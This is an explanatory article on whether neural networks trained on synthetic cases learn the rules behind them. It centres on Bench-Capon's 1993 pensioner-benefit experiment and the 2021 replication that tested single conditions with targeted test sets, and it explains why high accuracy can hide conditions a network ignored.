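# Whether neural networks learn the rules of synthetic decision tasks, and whether their explanations show it

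## Rationales, conditions and tasks with known rules

Neural networks learn to make decisions from examples without being given the rule behind them, so a network may decide nearly every case correctly and still follow a different rule from the one that produced the decisions. A small line of research in artificial intelligence and law studies this possibility using rules that the researchers write themselves. A program generates cases and decides them by the rule, a network trains on the results, and the researchers check whether the network has learned the rule or only the answers it usually gives. *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (Bench-Capon, 1993) began this research with an invented benefit for pensioners. Its networks decided about 99% of new cases correctly while treating two of the benefit's six requirements as always met.

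Each such requirement is a condition, and the set of conditions that determines the decisions is their rationale. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021), which turned the 1993 check into a general method, defines a rationale as the knowledge structure that can justify a decision, such as a rule. Rationales are particularly important in law. In image or speech recognition, as Bench-Capon points out, a correct answer is justification enough, but an office that refuses a pensioner money must be able to name the requirement the pensioner failed.

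### How a network learns, and what accuracy measures

A feed-forward neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers. A case enters as a row of numbers called features, such as an age, a distance, or a 1 or 0 for whether the applicant is married to the patient. The features go to a layer of nodes. Each node multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products and a further number called a bias, and puts the total z through a fixed curve such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The results go to the next layer, which has its own weights. A single node at the end gives the decision, with an output near 1 for granting the benefit and near 0 for refusing it. The layers between the inputs and this final node are called hidden layers. The smallest network in Bench-Capon's experiment had 64 inputs, 12 hidden nodes and one output, which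 makes 780 weights and 13 biases.

The weights and biases start at random values. Training needs cases with known decisions, called labels. The network computes its outputs for a batch of cases, and a loss function measures how far they are from the labels, for example as the average squared difference. The training program then shifts every weight and bias a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares this procedure, called gradient descent, to finding the lowest point of a dark landscape by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. One pass through the training cases is an epoch, and training usually takes many. The procedure adjusts the network only to lower the loss, and no step refers to a rule.

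A network with enough weights could memorise its training cases, so researchers test it on cases held back from training, called the test set. Accuracy is the share of test cases on which the network's decision matches the label. Bench-Capon's test cases came from the same program as the training cases, with a different random seed. This is normal practice, and accuracy therefore measures how well the network does on new cases of the same kind, in the same proportions.

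In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but performed at chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and tests on similar pictures cannot distinguish between them.

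### The intended rule, the learned rule and the explanation

The intended rationale is the rule that generated the labels. The learned rationale is the rule that the network's behaviour follows, which can be found by giving the network cases and looking at its outputs. This rule may be untidy and may not fit into a sentence. The learned rationale is sound where it agrees with the intended one. An explanation, by contrast, is an account of the network's decision that comes from a tool or from the model itself. SHAP and LIME, the two most important tools here, score how much each feature contributed to a decision. A language model can also produce a written explanation of its decision, which may or may not be accurate.

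Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, make the same distinction between the features responsible for the label when the data was generated and the features that influence the model's prediction. In their view, a good explanation describes the features that influence the prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation.

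The rule in the data is easy to confuse with the rule a network has learned. *OpenXAI* (2022), which presents a set of tests for explanation tools, gives an example in which the labels depend only on features A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A network can then be very accurate using C and D. A tool that identifies C and D as the important features describes this network correctly, but anyone who checks the tool against the rule in the data will mark it wrong, and will pass a tool that misdescribes the network by identifying A and B. Trained networks do differ from their data in this way. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) includes a plot of a network whose decisions disagree with the importance scores built into its synthetic training data.

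If a network's weights are set by hand instead of trained, its rule is known. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) do this for most of the tests in *XAI-Units*. This works for testing explanation tools, but it cannot show what networks learn. The experiments on benefit rules therefore use trained networks, and have to establish the learned rationale separately, mostly with test cases in which only one condition is in doubt.

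### Why researchers invent the cases

Bench-Capon gave two reasons for using an artificial problem. In a real domain that nobody fully understands, nobody can judge the rationale a network has arrived at. An artificial problem also lets the experimenter use a program to produce training and test cases with whatever properties they want.

The first reason is more important. A benefits office has statutes and files of past decisions, but *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, by Steging, Renooij and colleagues, which describes the datasets in full, mentions that real decisions about benefits of this type often have a high error rate. If a network disagreed with a past decision, nobody could tell which was wrong without the full rule. Image recognition has the same problem. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes the correct explanation of a network's decision as "fundamentally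 ill-defined" for real-world datasets, since the network may rely on shortcuts far from human intuition. Its experiments use synthetic pictures of circles, squares and triangles instead.

Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, call data of this kind simulated data, which rest entirely on the maker's background knowledge and assumptions and represent the world only as well as those do. They argue that simulation can be reliable where the assumptions are as firm as the rules of a game like Go. For an invented benefit, the labels meet this standard, because they follow from a rule the researchers made up, which cannot be a mistaken account of a real one. But the program also has to set how many applicants are decades too young, how many miss by a few pounds, and how many fail on several counts at once, and Steging and colleagues concede that their mix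 of cases may not be realistic. Accuracy depends on this mix, so a figure of 99% on generated cases is little guide to how accurate the same network would be in an actual office.

Inventing the rule also removes open texture, which was part of what drew Bench-Capon to the subject. Open texture is the vagueness that remains in legal terms however carefully someone drafts them, so the wording does not settle every case. A benefit with an age limit of exactly 60 has no such vagueness, and Bench-Capon admits that the problem only looks open-textured to someone who does not know the conditions. The same paper reports broadly identical results for versions of the experiment with blurred limits, but gives no figures for them.

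### The pensioner benefit

The fictional benefit pays pensioners' expenses for visiting a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant qualifies by meeting all six conditions:

Eligible ⇔ C1 ∧ C2 ∧ C3 ∧ C4 ∧ C5 ∧ C6

Here ∧ means "and"; in the table below, ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

| Condition | In words | As a formula | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | The applicant is of pensionable age, 60 for a woman and 65 for a man | (Gender = female ∧ Age ≥ 60) ∨ (Gender = male ∧ Age ≥ 65) | threshold that depends on another feature |
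| C2 | The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years | at least 4 of Con1, …, Con5 are true | counting |
| C3 | The applicant is the patient's spouse | Spouse | yes/no |
| C4 | The applicant is not absent from the UK | ¬Absent | yes/no, negative |
| C5 | The applicant's capital does not exceed £3,000 | ¬(Resources ≥ 3000) | threshold |
| C6 | The hospital is less than 50 miles away for an in-patient, 50 miles or more for an out-patient | (Type = in ∧ Distance < 50) ∨ (Type = out ∧ Distance ≥ 50) | exclusive-or |

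(Words and formula part company at one point. An applicant with exactly £3,000 passes under the words and fails under the formula, a discrepancy that affects one value in ten thousand.)

The conditions draw on twelve features:

| Feature | Possible values | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | whole numbers from 0 to 100 | C1 |
| Gender | male or female | C1 |
| Con1 to Con5 (contribution paid, one feature per year) | true or false | C2 |
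| Spouse | true or false | C3 |
| Absent | true or false | C4 |
| Resources | whole numbers from 0 to 10,000 | C5 |
| Type (of patient) | in or out | C6 |
| Distance (to the hospital) | whole numbers from 0 to 100 | C6 |

Each case also has 52 noise features, whole numbers from 0 to 100 with no bearing on the decision, for a total of 64 features. Bench-Capon added them to see whether irrelevant facts do harm. Neural networks were attractive because nobody would need to understand the domain, but someone who does not know which facts matter will feed in every fact available.

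Drawing all twelve relevant features uniformly and independently from their ranges would produce an eligible pensioner only about once in 370 cases, so a network that refused everyone would be 99.7% accurate. The programs avoid this by generating half of the cases to satisfy all six conditions.

Steging and colleagues list the conditions in order of expected difficulty: spouse, absence, capital, contributions, age, distance. Spouse and absence each depend on a single yes/no feature. Capital also depends on a single feature, but the network has to learn where the cut-off is. For contributions, no single year is necessary, since a pensioner can miss any one of the five. In the age condition, the cut-off depends on gender, which makes a difference only from 60 to 64. A network that applied a limit of 60 to everybody would misjudge only men of those five ages, about 2.5% of people drawn at random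 from the table's ranges, so the error would barely lower ordinary accuracy.

No feature appears in more than one condition, so an experimenter can vary the features of one condition over their whole range while keeping the other five conditions satisfied.

### Exclusive-or

The distance condition is hardest because a long distance counts against the visitor of an in-patient but in favour of the visitor of an out-patient. This pattern is an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Here the statements are that the patient is an out-patient and that the hospital is less than 50 miles away.

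| Out-patient? | Less than 50 miles? | C6 satisfied? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no |

If all four rows are equally common, someone who knows only the patient type can predict the decision no better than by tossing a coin, because the two in-patient rows contain one yes and one no, and so do the two out-patient rows. The same is true of distance, but the two features together always determine the decision. A list of correlations between single features and decisions would therefore show no correlation for either feature.

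This pattern, called exclusive-or, is an old difficulty for neural networks. A perceptron, the earliest type, has no hidden layer and outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. To reproduce the table, with yes as 1 and no as 0, it would need b ≤ 0, w₂ + b > 0, w₁ + b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. The two middle inequalities add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and the outer two to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy all four. A network with a hidden layer can reproduce the table. Hanada builds one from three perceptrons, one that detects "at least one", one that detects "not both", and an output node that requires both conditions.

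A network that can represent the pattern may still learn it slowly. Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, trained a minimal network with two hidden nodes and nine adjustable numbers on just these four rows. In the run they examine most closely, its output stayed around 0.5 on every row, favouring neither answer, for some 70,000 epochs before the outputs moved apart towards 0 and 1.

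The whole benefit rule does not need a much larger network. Conditions C2 to C5 need one hidden node each, since each compares a sum or a single value with a limit. C1 also needs only one, because it can be restated as requiring that age, plus 5 for a woman, be at least 65. C6 needs two nodes, one for a nearby in-patient and one for a distant out-patient, which are never on together. The output node then only has to switch on when six of the seven hidden nodes are on. With steep enough activation curves, seven hidden nodes reproduce every decision under the rule, and Bench-Capon's smallest network had twelve. If a network of that size misses a condition, the cause is the training cases or the training procedure, since the network is large enough to represent the rule.

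## The 1993 pensioner benefit experiment

Bench-Capon's networks had enough nodes to represent the whole benefit rule, but they missed two of its conditions. This was because of the training cases. The same kind of network did much better when Bench-Capon trained it on cases with a different mix of failed conditions.

Bench-Capon wanted to find out whether a network can learn to classify cases successfully from past cases alone, whether someone who examines the trained network can find an acceptable rationale for its decisions, and whether they can derive the rules of the domain from it. Critics at the time objected that neural networks gave decisions without explanations. Some researchers had replied that one could recover the rationale from a network's weights or convert its internals into symbolic rules, and Bench-Capon wanted to test those replies as well as the network's accuracy.

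### Two ways to generate a rejected applicant

A LISP program generated 2,400 training cases, half of them eligible. For each eligible case, it picked random values from the range that satisfies each condition. It divided the 1,200 ineligible cases into six groups of 200, one for each condition, and every case in a group fails that condition. Applicants in the age group, for example, are all too young. The program drew the other features at random from their full range, so an applicant who is too young may also be too rich, abroad, or not married to the patient. As a result, nearly all the ineligible applicants fail more than one condition.

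Rijsbosch (2021), in *Responsible AI*, calls this a multiple-fail set, and Steging and colleagues call it type A. The alternative is a single-fail set, or type B. It has the same eligible half and the same six groups of 200, but each applicant in those groups fails only one condition. Applicants in the age group, for example, satisfy the other five conditions.

Bench-Capon first trained three networks on the multiple-fail set, each with 64 inputs and one output. The first had one hidden layer of 12 nodes, the second had two layers of 24 and 6, and the third had three layers of 24, 10 and 3. Other shapes made little difference. All three networks converged, meaning that their outputs came close enough to the correct decisions on a preset number of training cases. On 2,000 new multiple-fail cases, they scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%, with 15, 22 and 25 errors. Bench-Capon thought this might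 be good enough even for a legal application.

### Output plotted against age and distance

To find out what the networks had learned about pensionable age, Bench-Capon built a test set of applicants who met the other five conditions. Their ages ran from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for both men and women. Only age could disqualify these applicants, so the output should stay at 0 until 60 for women and 65 for men, then jump to 1.

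The networks with one or two hidden layers gave outputs close to 1 even at very low ages, and sex made no difference. A five-year-old who met the other conditions would have qualified for the benefit. The three-layer network did respond to age and sex, but it accepted people who were far too young, and its age limits for men and women were 15 years apart instead of 5.

The plot for distance was worse. All three networks gave a flat line close to 1, so they treated the distance condition as met regardless of the distance or the type of patient.

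### Why four conditions are nearly enough

Bench-Capon explained the high accuracy with arithmetic. A system that checks only whether the applicant is the patient's spouse, and assumes that the other conditions are met, correctly rejects the 200 applicants in the spouse group. If half of the remaining 1,000 also happen not to be spouses, it correctly rejects those 500 too. Checking a single condition therefore gives 700 correct rejections out of 1,200.

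In general, a system that checks k of the six conditions goes wrong only on applicants from the other 6 − k groups who happen to satisfy all k conditions that it does check. With 200 applicants per group, their expected number is

200 × (6 − k) / 2ᵏ

For k = 4 this gives 400/16 = 25 errors. The eligible cases cause no errors, since they meet every condition that the system assumes is met. A system that ignores two conditions therefore decides 2,375 of 2,400 cases correctly. Bench-Capon gives this as 98.95%, which is very close to the networks' scores.

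In a single-fail set the other conditions offer no such help, and the expected number of errors is simply 200 × (6 − k).

| Conditions checked | Errors in 2,400 multiple-fail cases | Accuracy | Errors in 2,400 single-fail cases | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | 79.2% | 1,000 | 58.3% |
| 2 | 200 | 91.7% | 800 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 75 | 96.9% | 600 | 75.0% |
| 4 | 25 | 99.0% | 400 | 83.3% |
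| 5 | about 6 | 99.7% | 200 | 91.7% |
| 6 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The calculation assumes that each condition fails half the time. *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (Možina, Žabkar and colleagues, 2006), which reused the data and has Bench-Capon as a co-author, supports this assumption. It says that the program decided at random, separately for each remaining condition, whether the applicant satisfied it. Steging and colleagues instead draw the features themselves at random, so some conditions fail much more often than others. With their ranges, a random applicant fails the contributions condition 81% of the time and the capital condition 70%. They put the average at 4.1 failed conditions per rejected applicant, where coin tosses would give 3.5. This makes the problem worse, because a system that checked everything except age and distance would make about 6 errors in 2,400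 such cases instead of 25.

The same arithmetic shows that the training cases contained little information about age. On the coin-toss assumption, only one applicant in 32 from the age group satisfies the other five conditions. A training set of 2,400 cases therefore contains about six people whose rejection depends on their age, and about six whose rejection depends on the distance to the hospital. A network that gets all twelve wrong loses half a percentage point of accuracy.

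Bench-Capon then ran the trained networks on single-fail cases, where they scored 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%. Bench-Capon took the drop in accuracy as support for the analysis, and the drop does confirm that the networks were relying on failures that come in groups. But the scores are lower than the analysis predicts. A system that applied four conditions perfectly would score 83.3%, and these networks did about as well as one that applied three.

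So the networks had probably not fully learned the other four conditions either. A network adds up evidence, and one failed condition may lower the total without bringing it below the threshold for acceptance. The three or four failed conditions in a multiple-fail case are usually enough to do so, but a single-fail case has only one. Bench-Capon plotted only age and distance. Rijsbosch later tested all six conditions and found that the networks had fully learned none of them.

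### Retraining on single-fail cases

Next, Bench-Capon trained the networks on a single-fail set of the same size. The three-layer network no longer converged and never got much above 80%. The other two did well on both tests.

| Network | Trained on multiple-fail, tested on multiple-fail | Trained on multiple-fail, tested on single-fail | Trained on single-fail, tested on multiple-fail | Trained on single-fail, tested on single-fail |
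| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hidden layer | 99.25% | 72.25% | 99.25% | 97.91% |
| Two hidden layers | 98.90% | 76.67% | 99.00% | 98.08% |
| Three hidden layers | 98.75% | 74.33% | did not converge | did not converge |

The plots improved as well. Output now rose steeply with age, and the limits for men and women were the correct five years apart, but both were 15 years too low, at 45 for women and 50 for men. For distance, the output now went in opposite directions for in-patients and out-patients, as it should. The limit for in-patients was almost exact, while visitors of out-patients qualified at about 40 miles instead of 50.

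Bench-Capon calls this rationale much more acceptable, though still imperfect, and does not explain why the age limits are so low. The network can misplace them by 15 years and still be 98% accurate because only one case in twelve in a single-fail test fails on age. If ages are evenly spread, about a quarter of those applicants fall in the 15-year gap, so the misplaced limits lower accuracy by about two percentage points. A single-fail test is much better than a multiple-fail test at revealing that a network has ignored a condition, but it is still an imprecise way to find where the network has put a threshold.

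The improvement for sex comes from a difference in the data. Možina and colleagues report that every man from 60 to 64 in their 2,400 cases also failed some other condition, so no decision depended on sex. They conclude that one should not really blame a learning system for missing it. This outcome was likely. If ages are evenly spread, the age group contains about eight men aged 60 to 64, each with a one in 32 chance of satisfying every other condition, so roughly four in five multiple-fail sets would contain no case that depends on sex. In a single-fail set, the decision depends on sex for all eight or so of these men.

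### The inverted network

To see whether one could derive rules from a network, Bench-Capon trained an inverted network on the data, with the decision as the input and the 64 features as the outputs. When the input was set to "eligible", the network produced a value between 0 and 1 for each feature. Bench-Capon expected a value of about 0.5 for a feature with no bearing on the decision, and ranked the features by how far their values were from 0.5.

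The table lists the twelve highest-ranked features, followed by the two that define the distance condition. The last column gives each feature's average value among eligible applicants, scaled to run from 0 to 1. These averages follow from the conditions and from the ranges that Steging and colleagues use, if all qualifying values are equally common.

| Feature | Output of the inverted network | Average among eligible applicants |
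| --- | --- | --- |
| Spouse | 0.995 | 1 |
| Absent | 0.016 | 0 |
| Contribution 5 | 0.920 | 0.83 |
| Capital | 0.118 | 0.15 |
| Contribution 1 | 0.875 | 0.83 |
| Contribution 4 | 0.819 | 0.83 |
| Contribution 2 | 0.809 | 0.83 |
| Contribution 3 | 0.797 | 0.83 |
| Age | 0.779 | 0.81 |
| Noise 8 | 0.776 | 0.5 |
| Noise 16 | 0.720 | 0.5 |
| Sex (male = 1) | 0.354 | 0.5 |
| Distance | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Patient type | 0.409 | 0.5 |

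Bench-Capon found the ranking relatively encouraging. Ten of the twelve relevant features are in it, and the direction of their influence is right: being absent or having a lot of capital counts against an applicant. Two noise features rank above sex, which Bench-Capon attributes to spurious correlation. (That cannot be the whole story if the noise was evenly spread, because the average of such a feature over 1,200 eligible applicants would be within a few hundredths of 0.5. Either these two features had lopsided values to begin with, or the inverted network had not settled on the averages.)

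Steging, Renooij and Verheij explain in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* that distance and patient type are missing because their condition is an exclusive-or, for which inversion gives about 0.5 for both features. Eligible visitors of in-patients live 0 to 49 miles from the hospital and eligible visitors of out-patients live 50 miles or more away, so the average distance is in the middle of the range, as it would be if distance did not matter.

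The last column also points to a problem that the 1993 paper does not discuss. The ranking is evidence about the data and only indirectly about what the original networks had learned. For most of the relevant features, the inverted network did little more than reproduce the averages of the eligible cases. Age is well away from 0.5 because eligible people are old, whether or not any classifier uses age. The eligible cases in both training sets are generated in the same way, so the ranking should be much the same for either set, even though the networks trained on one set ignored age and those trained on the other did not.

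Even a perfect list of the relevant features would not give the rules. For a single feature such as capital, one can vary its value, plot the output and read off the approximate threshold. For combinations, one first has to know which features belong together, and 64 features make 2,016 pairs. Bench-Capon tried other published techniques for extracting rules, but they did not find the connections either. He concludes that a trained network may help someone test and refine an existing hypothesis about the rule, but is not so useful for coming up with one.

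### Accuracy and independent knowledge

Bench-Capon concluded that high performance does not prove that the rationale is sound, and that evaluating the rationale requires independent knowledge of the domain. The best evidence for this is the retraining. It left the one-layer network's score on the multiple-fail test unchanged and raised the two-layer network's by a tenth of a percentage point, or two cases in 2,000. Yet both networks went from ignoring age and distance to applying both roughly correctly, so someone with only the multiple-fail test would have had no reason to prefer the retrained networks.

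The paper adds that the most accurate network need not have the soundest rationale, since the three-layer network was the only one of the first three to respond to age and also the least accurate. This evidence is weaker because the best and worst networks differed by ten errors in 2,000 cases, and the paper reports one figure per network without showing how much the scores vary between training runs.

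Bench-Capon could tell that the networks had missed two conditions only because the conditions were known in advance. Otherwise, the four that the networks seemed to use would have looked like the whole rule. Making a single-fail set also requires knowing the conditions. In an unfamiliar domain, nobody could tell which kind of training set they had, and accuracy would not reveal it, because the networks scored about 98% or 99% on new cases of the kind they had trained on. The raw weights did not help either, as nothing in them suggested that sex was more important than some of the noise. If people know enough to build the right cases and check the result, the work starts to resemble building an ordinary rule-based system.

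Hunter (1996), in *Commercialising Legal Neural Networks*, recommends that lawyers get some explanation from a network by changing one attribute of a case and checking whether the output changes. If it does, the case may well depend on that attribute. Bench-Capon did this with age. On the first one-layer network, this test would have suggested to a lawyer that a client's age makes no difference to a claim for a pensioners' benefit. The lawyer would have needed to know the rule already to see that this was wrong.

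Hunter also objects to training networks on hypothetical cases, and names Bench-Capon's experiment as one that relies on them entirely. Such cases come from a rule, so the network can only simulate the rule, which a conventional program would do better. This is good advice for a firm that wants to predict what judges will do. It does not count against the experiment, because Bench-Capon was testing whether a network recovers the rule behind its training cases, not trying to build a useful predictor. The network recovered the rule only in part, even though the labels had no errors and the rule never changed.

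### Which set do real claims resemble?

If real files look like the multiple-fail set, a network trained on them can ignore whole conditions and nobody will notice from its accuracy. The danger is smaller if they look like the single-fail set, which Bench-Capon thought more likely in 1993. He argued that people tend to claim a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it, so those who are turned down should mostly fail on one or two conditions, and by a small margin. He did not regard this argument as conclusive, because it assumes that claimants have some understanding of the conditions.

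In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging and colleagues take the opposite view, calling the multiple-fail set the most realistic because the experimenter controls very little of its distribution, "just as in non-artificial datasets". This is not a strong argument, because drawing every feature independently and evenly is also a choice of distribution, and it produces many implausible cases, such as married ten-year-olds who live abroad. Steging and colleagues have also not held this view consistently. In their replication of the 1993 experiment, they remark in passing that a benefit is typically denied because of a single condition, which is close to Bench-Capon's position. In a later description of the datasets, co-written with Bench-Capon, they claim only that the multiple-fail set assigns an equal share of the rejections to each condition.

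Bench-Capon's argument is the better one, but it does not quite describe the single-fail set either. Claimants who have weighed their chances would miss a condition only narrowly, for example by being 58 or having £3,200 in the bank. In a single-fail set, a rejected applicant fails only one condition but may fail it by any amount, and most of those who are too young are too young by decades. Real near-misses might be better training material than either set, because Bench-Capon also concluded that a network is more likely to identify a condition correctly when more of its training cases lie near the boundary. None of these papers has figures from a benefits office that could settle the matter.

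The mix of claims can also change while a network is in use. Suppose an office trains a network on years of files full of claims that fail several conditions, then publishes a leaflet that explains the conditions so clearly that people with such claims stop applying. Most of the claims that still fail would then fail only one condition, and the network's accuracy could drop from 99% towards the 72% to 77% that Bench-Capon measured on single-fail cases, even though the rule and the network had stayed the same.

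## The 2021 replication with tests for single conditions

A low score on single-fail cases shows that a network has missed something, but not which condition. Bench-Capon worked this out for age and distance by plotting outputs, but did not score either condition. In 2021 Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern software, added test sets to score each of the two conditions, and described the procedure as a general method for checking trained systems.

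### The three steps

The method goes as follows:

1. Measure the system's accuracy on ordinary test cases, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge of the domain to design test sets, each aimed at one element of the intended rationale, such as a single condition.
3. Run the system on these sets and compare its outputs with the correct ones.

Steging and colleagues measure accuracy first because they assume that nobody will examine the rationale of a system that decides badly. They leave it to the people in each field to decide how accurate a system must be. A human who knows at least part of the rule must design the test sets. The comparison requires only inputs and outputs, so it works for any kind of trained system. If the result is poor, the developers can change the training data and start again, as Bench-Capon did with single-fail cases. Steging and colleagues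 leave a general procedure for constructing the test sets to later work.

The 2021 replication compares its test sets to unit tests in software development. A programmer tests a function for pensionable age by calling it with a few ages whose correct answers are known, and a wrong answer points to a fault in that function. A neural network has no separate function for pensionable age to call, so the tester has to isolate the condition by choosing suitable cases. This isolates the condition less completely than a unit test does. If a network has set its limit for capital too low, it will refuse some applicants in the age test because of their savings, and its age score will drop.

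### The Age-Gender and Patient-Distance sets

Steging and colleagues build the test set for a condition the way Bench-Capon built the cases for the age plot. Every applicant satisfies the other five conditions, and the features of the tested condition vary over their whole range.

The Age-Gender set tests C1. It contains 40,000 applicants, 1,000 for each of the 40 combinations of sex and age, with ages spaced five years apart. Seventeen of these combinations are eligible (women at the nine ages from 60 to 100 and men at the eight from 65 to 100), so 42.5% of the applicants qualify. The Patient-Distance set tests C6 in the same way, with 1,000 applicants for each combination of patient type and distance, and distances spaced five miles apart. Exactly half of these applicants qualify.

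Given these percentages, a system that accepts everybody scores 42.5% on the Age-Gender set, and one that refuses everybody scores 57.5%. On the Patient-Distance set, both score 50%. Accepting everybody is the fairer baseline because all the applicants in these sets satisfy the other five conditions. A network that has learned those five and ignores the sixth will accept them all.

Because ages go up in steps of five, the Age-Gender score is a poor measure of whether a network distinguishes men from women. Only men aged exactly 60, one combination in 40, test the difference, so a network that applied a limit of 60 to everyone would score 97.5%. Steging and colleagues therefore also plot the outputs against age and distance.

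### Results over 50 runs

The 1993 paper does not give the activation function, the learning rate or the training procedure, so an exact replication was impossible. Steging and colleagues kept the three network shapes and used the sigmoid curve, which was usual in 1993, with Adam, a modern form of gradient descent. They trained on 2,400 cases, as Bench-Capon had, and also on 50,000, to make sure the conclusions were not due to too little data. They repeated every combination 50 times, each time generating new data and training and testing a new network.

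The table gives the average accuracy of the networks with one hidden layer, in per cent, with the standard deviation over the 50 runs.

| Training set | Multiple-fail test | Age-Gender | Patient-Distance | Single-fail test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-fail, 2,400 cases | 98.97 ± 0.19 | 52.14 ± 4.01 | 50.05 ± 0.09 | 72.39 ± 1.66 |
| Single-fail, 2,400 cases | 96.13 ± 0.66 | 86.40 ± 1.33 | 85.77 ± 5.21 | 90.51 ± 1.25 |
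| Multiple-fail, 50,000 cases | 99.80 ± 0.03 | 60.22 ± 3.87 | 64.44 ± 2.87 | 80.98 ± 1.47 |
| Single-fail, 50,000 cases | 99.64 ± 0.17 | 98.51 ± 0.47 | 97.17 ± 0.46 | 98.53 ± 0.15 |
| (Accepting everybody) | 50 | 42.5 | 50 | 50 |

The networks trained on 2,400 multiple-fail cases had not learned the distance condition at all. They scored what a network would score by accepting everybody, and the spread of 0.09 means this happened in practically every run. They did slightly better on age. Each combination of age and sex is worth 2.5 points, so 52% is about what a network would score if it refused applicants aged 5 and 10 and accepted everyone older.

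With 50,000 multiple-fail cases, accuracy rose to 99.80%, which leaves one error in 500. The condition scores rose too, but they were still poor. A Patient-Distance score of 64.44% means that the networks refused only about 29% of the applicants who were at the wrong distance, assuming they accepted nearly all of those at the right one. (Steging and colleagues later summarised the age result for this training set as 63.24%, which is the average over all three network shapes.)

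Training on single-fail cases improved both condition scores by more than 30 points with either training set size. Even with 2,400 such cases, the distance plot turned at 50 miles, whereas the plot for Bench-Capon's network had turned at 40. With 50,000, the age plot turned at 60 for women and 65 for men.

In 1993 the retrained networks did as well as the old ones on the multiple-fail test. In the replication they did worse, by almost three points with 2,400 training cases and by 0.16 points with 50,000. At both sizes, a developer who chose between the two networks by ordinary accuracy would therefore have picked the one with the worse rationale. The loss at the smaller size probably harmed eligible applicants. Rejected applicants in the multiple-fail test fail four conditions on average and are easy to refuse, so most of the errors were presumably wrongful rejections. If all of them were,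 the network turned away nearly 8% of eligible applicants.

The networks with two and three hidden layers mostly came within a few points of these figures. The exception was the three-layer network trained on 2,400 single-fail cases, which averaged 74.57% on Patient-Distance and varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Bench-Capon's three-layer network had not converged on such data either.

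### How many rejections depend on one condition

The figures below are the numbers of training cases from which a network could have learned about age or distance. Steging and colleagues do not count these cases, so the figures are calculated from the feature ranges they publish and averaged over many generated training sets.

A random applicant has at least four of the five contributions with probability 6/32, is the patient's spouse with probability 1/2, is in the UK with probability 1/2, and has less than £3,000 with probability 3/10. The probability of passing all four of these conditions is

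0.1875 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.014

or 1.4%. This is why a network that applied those four perfectly and ignored age and distance would make only about six errors in 2,400 multiple-fail cases. Its accuracy would be 99.8%, the same as the networks trained on 50,000 such cases achieved.

For the decision to depend on distance alone, the applicant must also be old enough, which has a probability of about 0.38 and leaves about 0.5% of the distance group. A multiple-fail training set of 2,400 has 200 applicants in this group, so it contains on average one applicant whose rejection depends on distance alone, and about a third of such sets contain none. A multiple-fail set of 50,000 contains about 22. Single-fail sets of the same two sizes contain 200 and about 4,170 such applicants.

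Steging and colleagues also trained networks on a simplified benefit, which is useful for checking this account. They found it hard to analyse a network with six conditions and 64 features, so they removed the noise and kept only the two difficult conditions:

Eligible ⇔ C1 ∧ C6

The cases now have four features: age, gender, patient type and distance. Applicants can fail only the age condition or the distance condition, and in a multiple-fail set, 38% of those at the wrong distance pass the age condition. A training set of 50,000 therefore contains nearly 4,800 rejections that depend on distance alone. A network that ignored distance would get all of them wrong and score about 90%, so even ordinary accuracy would be enough to reveal the error.

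The networks learned both conditions from these multiple-fail cases. With one hidden layer, they scored 99.12% on the multiple-fail test, 98.2% on the single-fail test, 99.68% on Age-Gender and 97.75% on Patient-Distance. Twelve hidden nodes and ordinary training are thus more than enough to learn the exclusive-or. The next table lists the calculated counts beside the scores of all the one-layer networks.

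| Training set | Rejections that depend on age alone | Age-Gender score | Rejections that depend on distance alone | Patient-Distance score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six conditions, multiple-fail, 2,400 | 1.4 | 52.14 | 1.1 | 50.05 |
| Six conditions, multiple-fail, 50,000 | 29 | 60.22 | 22 | 64.44 |
| Six conditions, single-fail, 2,400 | 200 | 86.40 | 200 | 85.77 |
| Six conditions, single-fail, 50,000 | 4,170 | 98.51 | 4,170 | 97.17 |
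| Two conditions, multiple-fail, 50,000 | 6,250 | 99.68 | 4,770 | 97.75 |
| Two conditions, single-fail, 50,000 | 12,500 | 99.67 | 12,500 | 98.04 |

The scores almost always rise with the counts, but the total number of cases predicts the scores much less well. Networks trained on the 2,400 single-fail cases learned far more about both conditions than those trained on the 50,000 multiple-fail cases.

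(The Patient-Distance score of 97.75% in the simplified task is probably closer to perfect than it looks. The test set has 3,234 cases, which fits 21 distances, two patient types and the 77 combinations of age and sex that qualify. A network that misjudged just one of the 42 combinations of distance and patient type would score 97.6%. The spread over the 50 runs was only 0.05, so the networks may all have stumbled at the same point, most likely at exactly 50 miles.)

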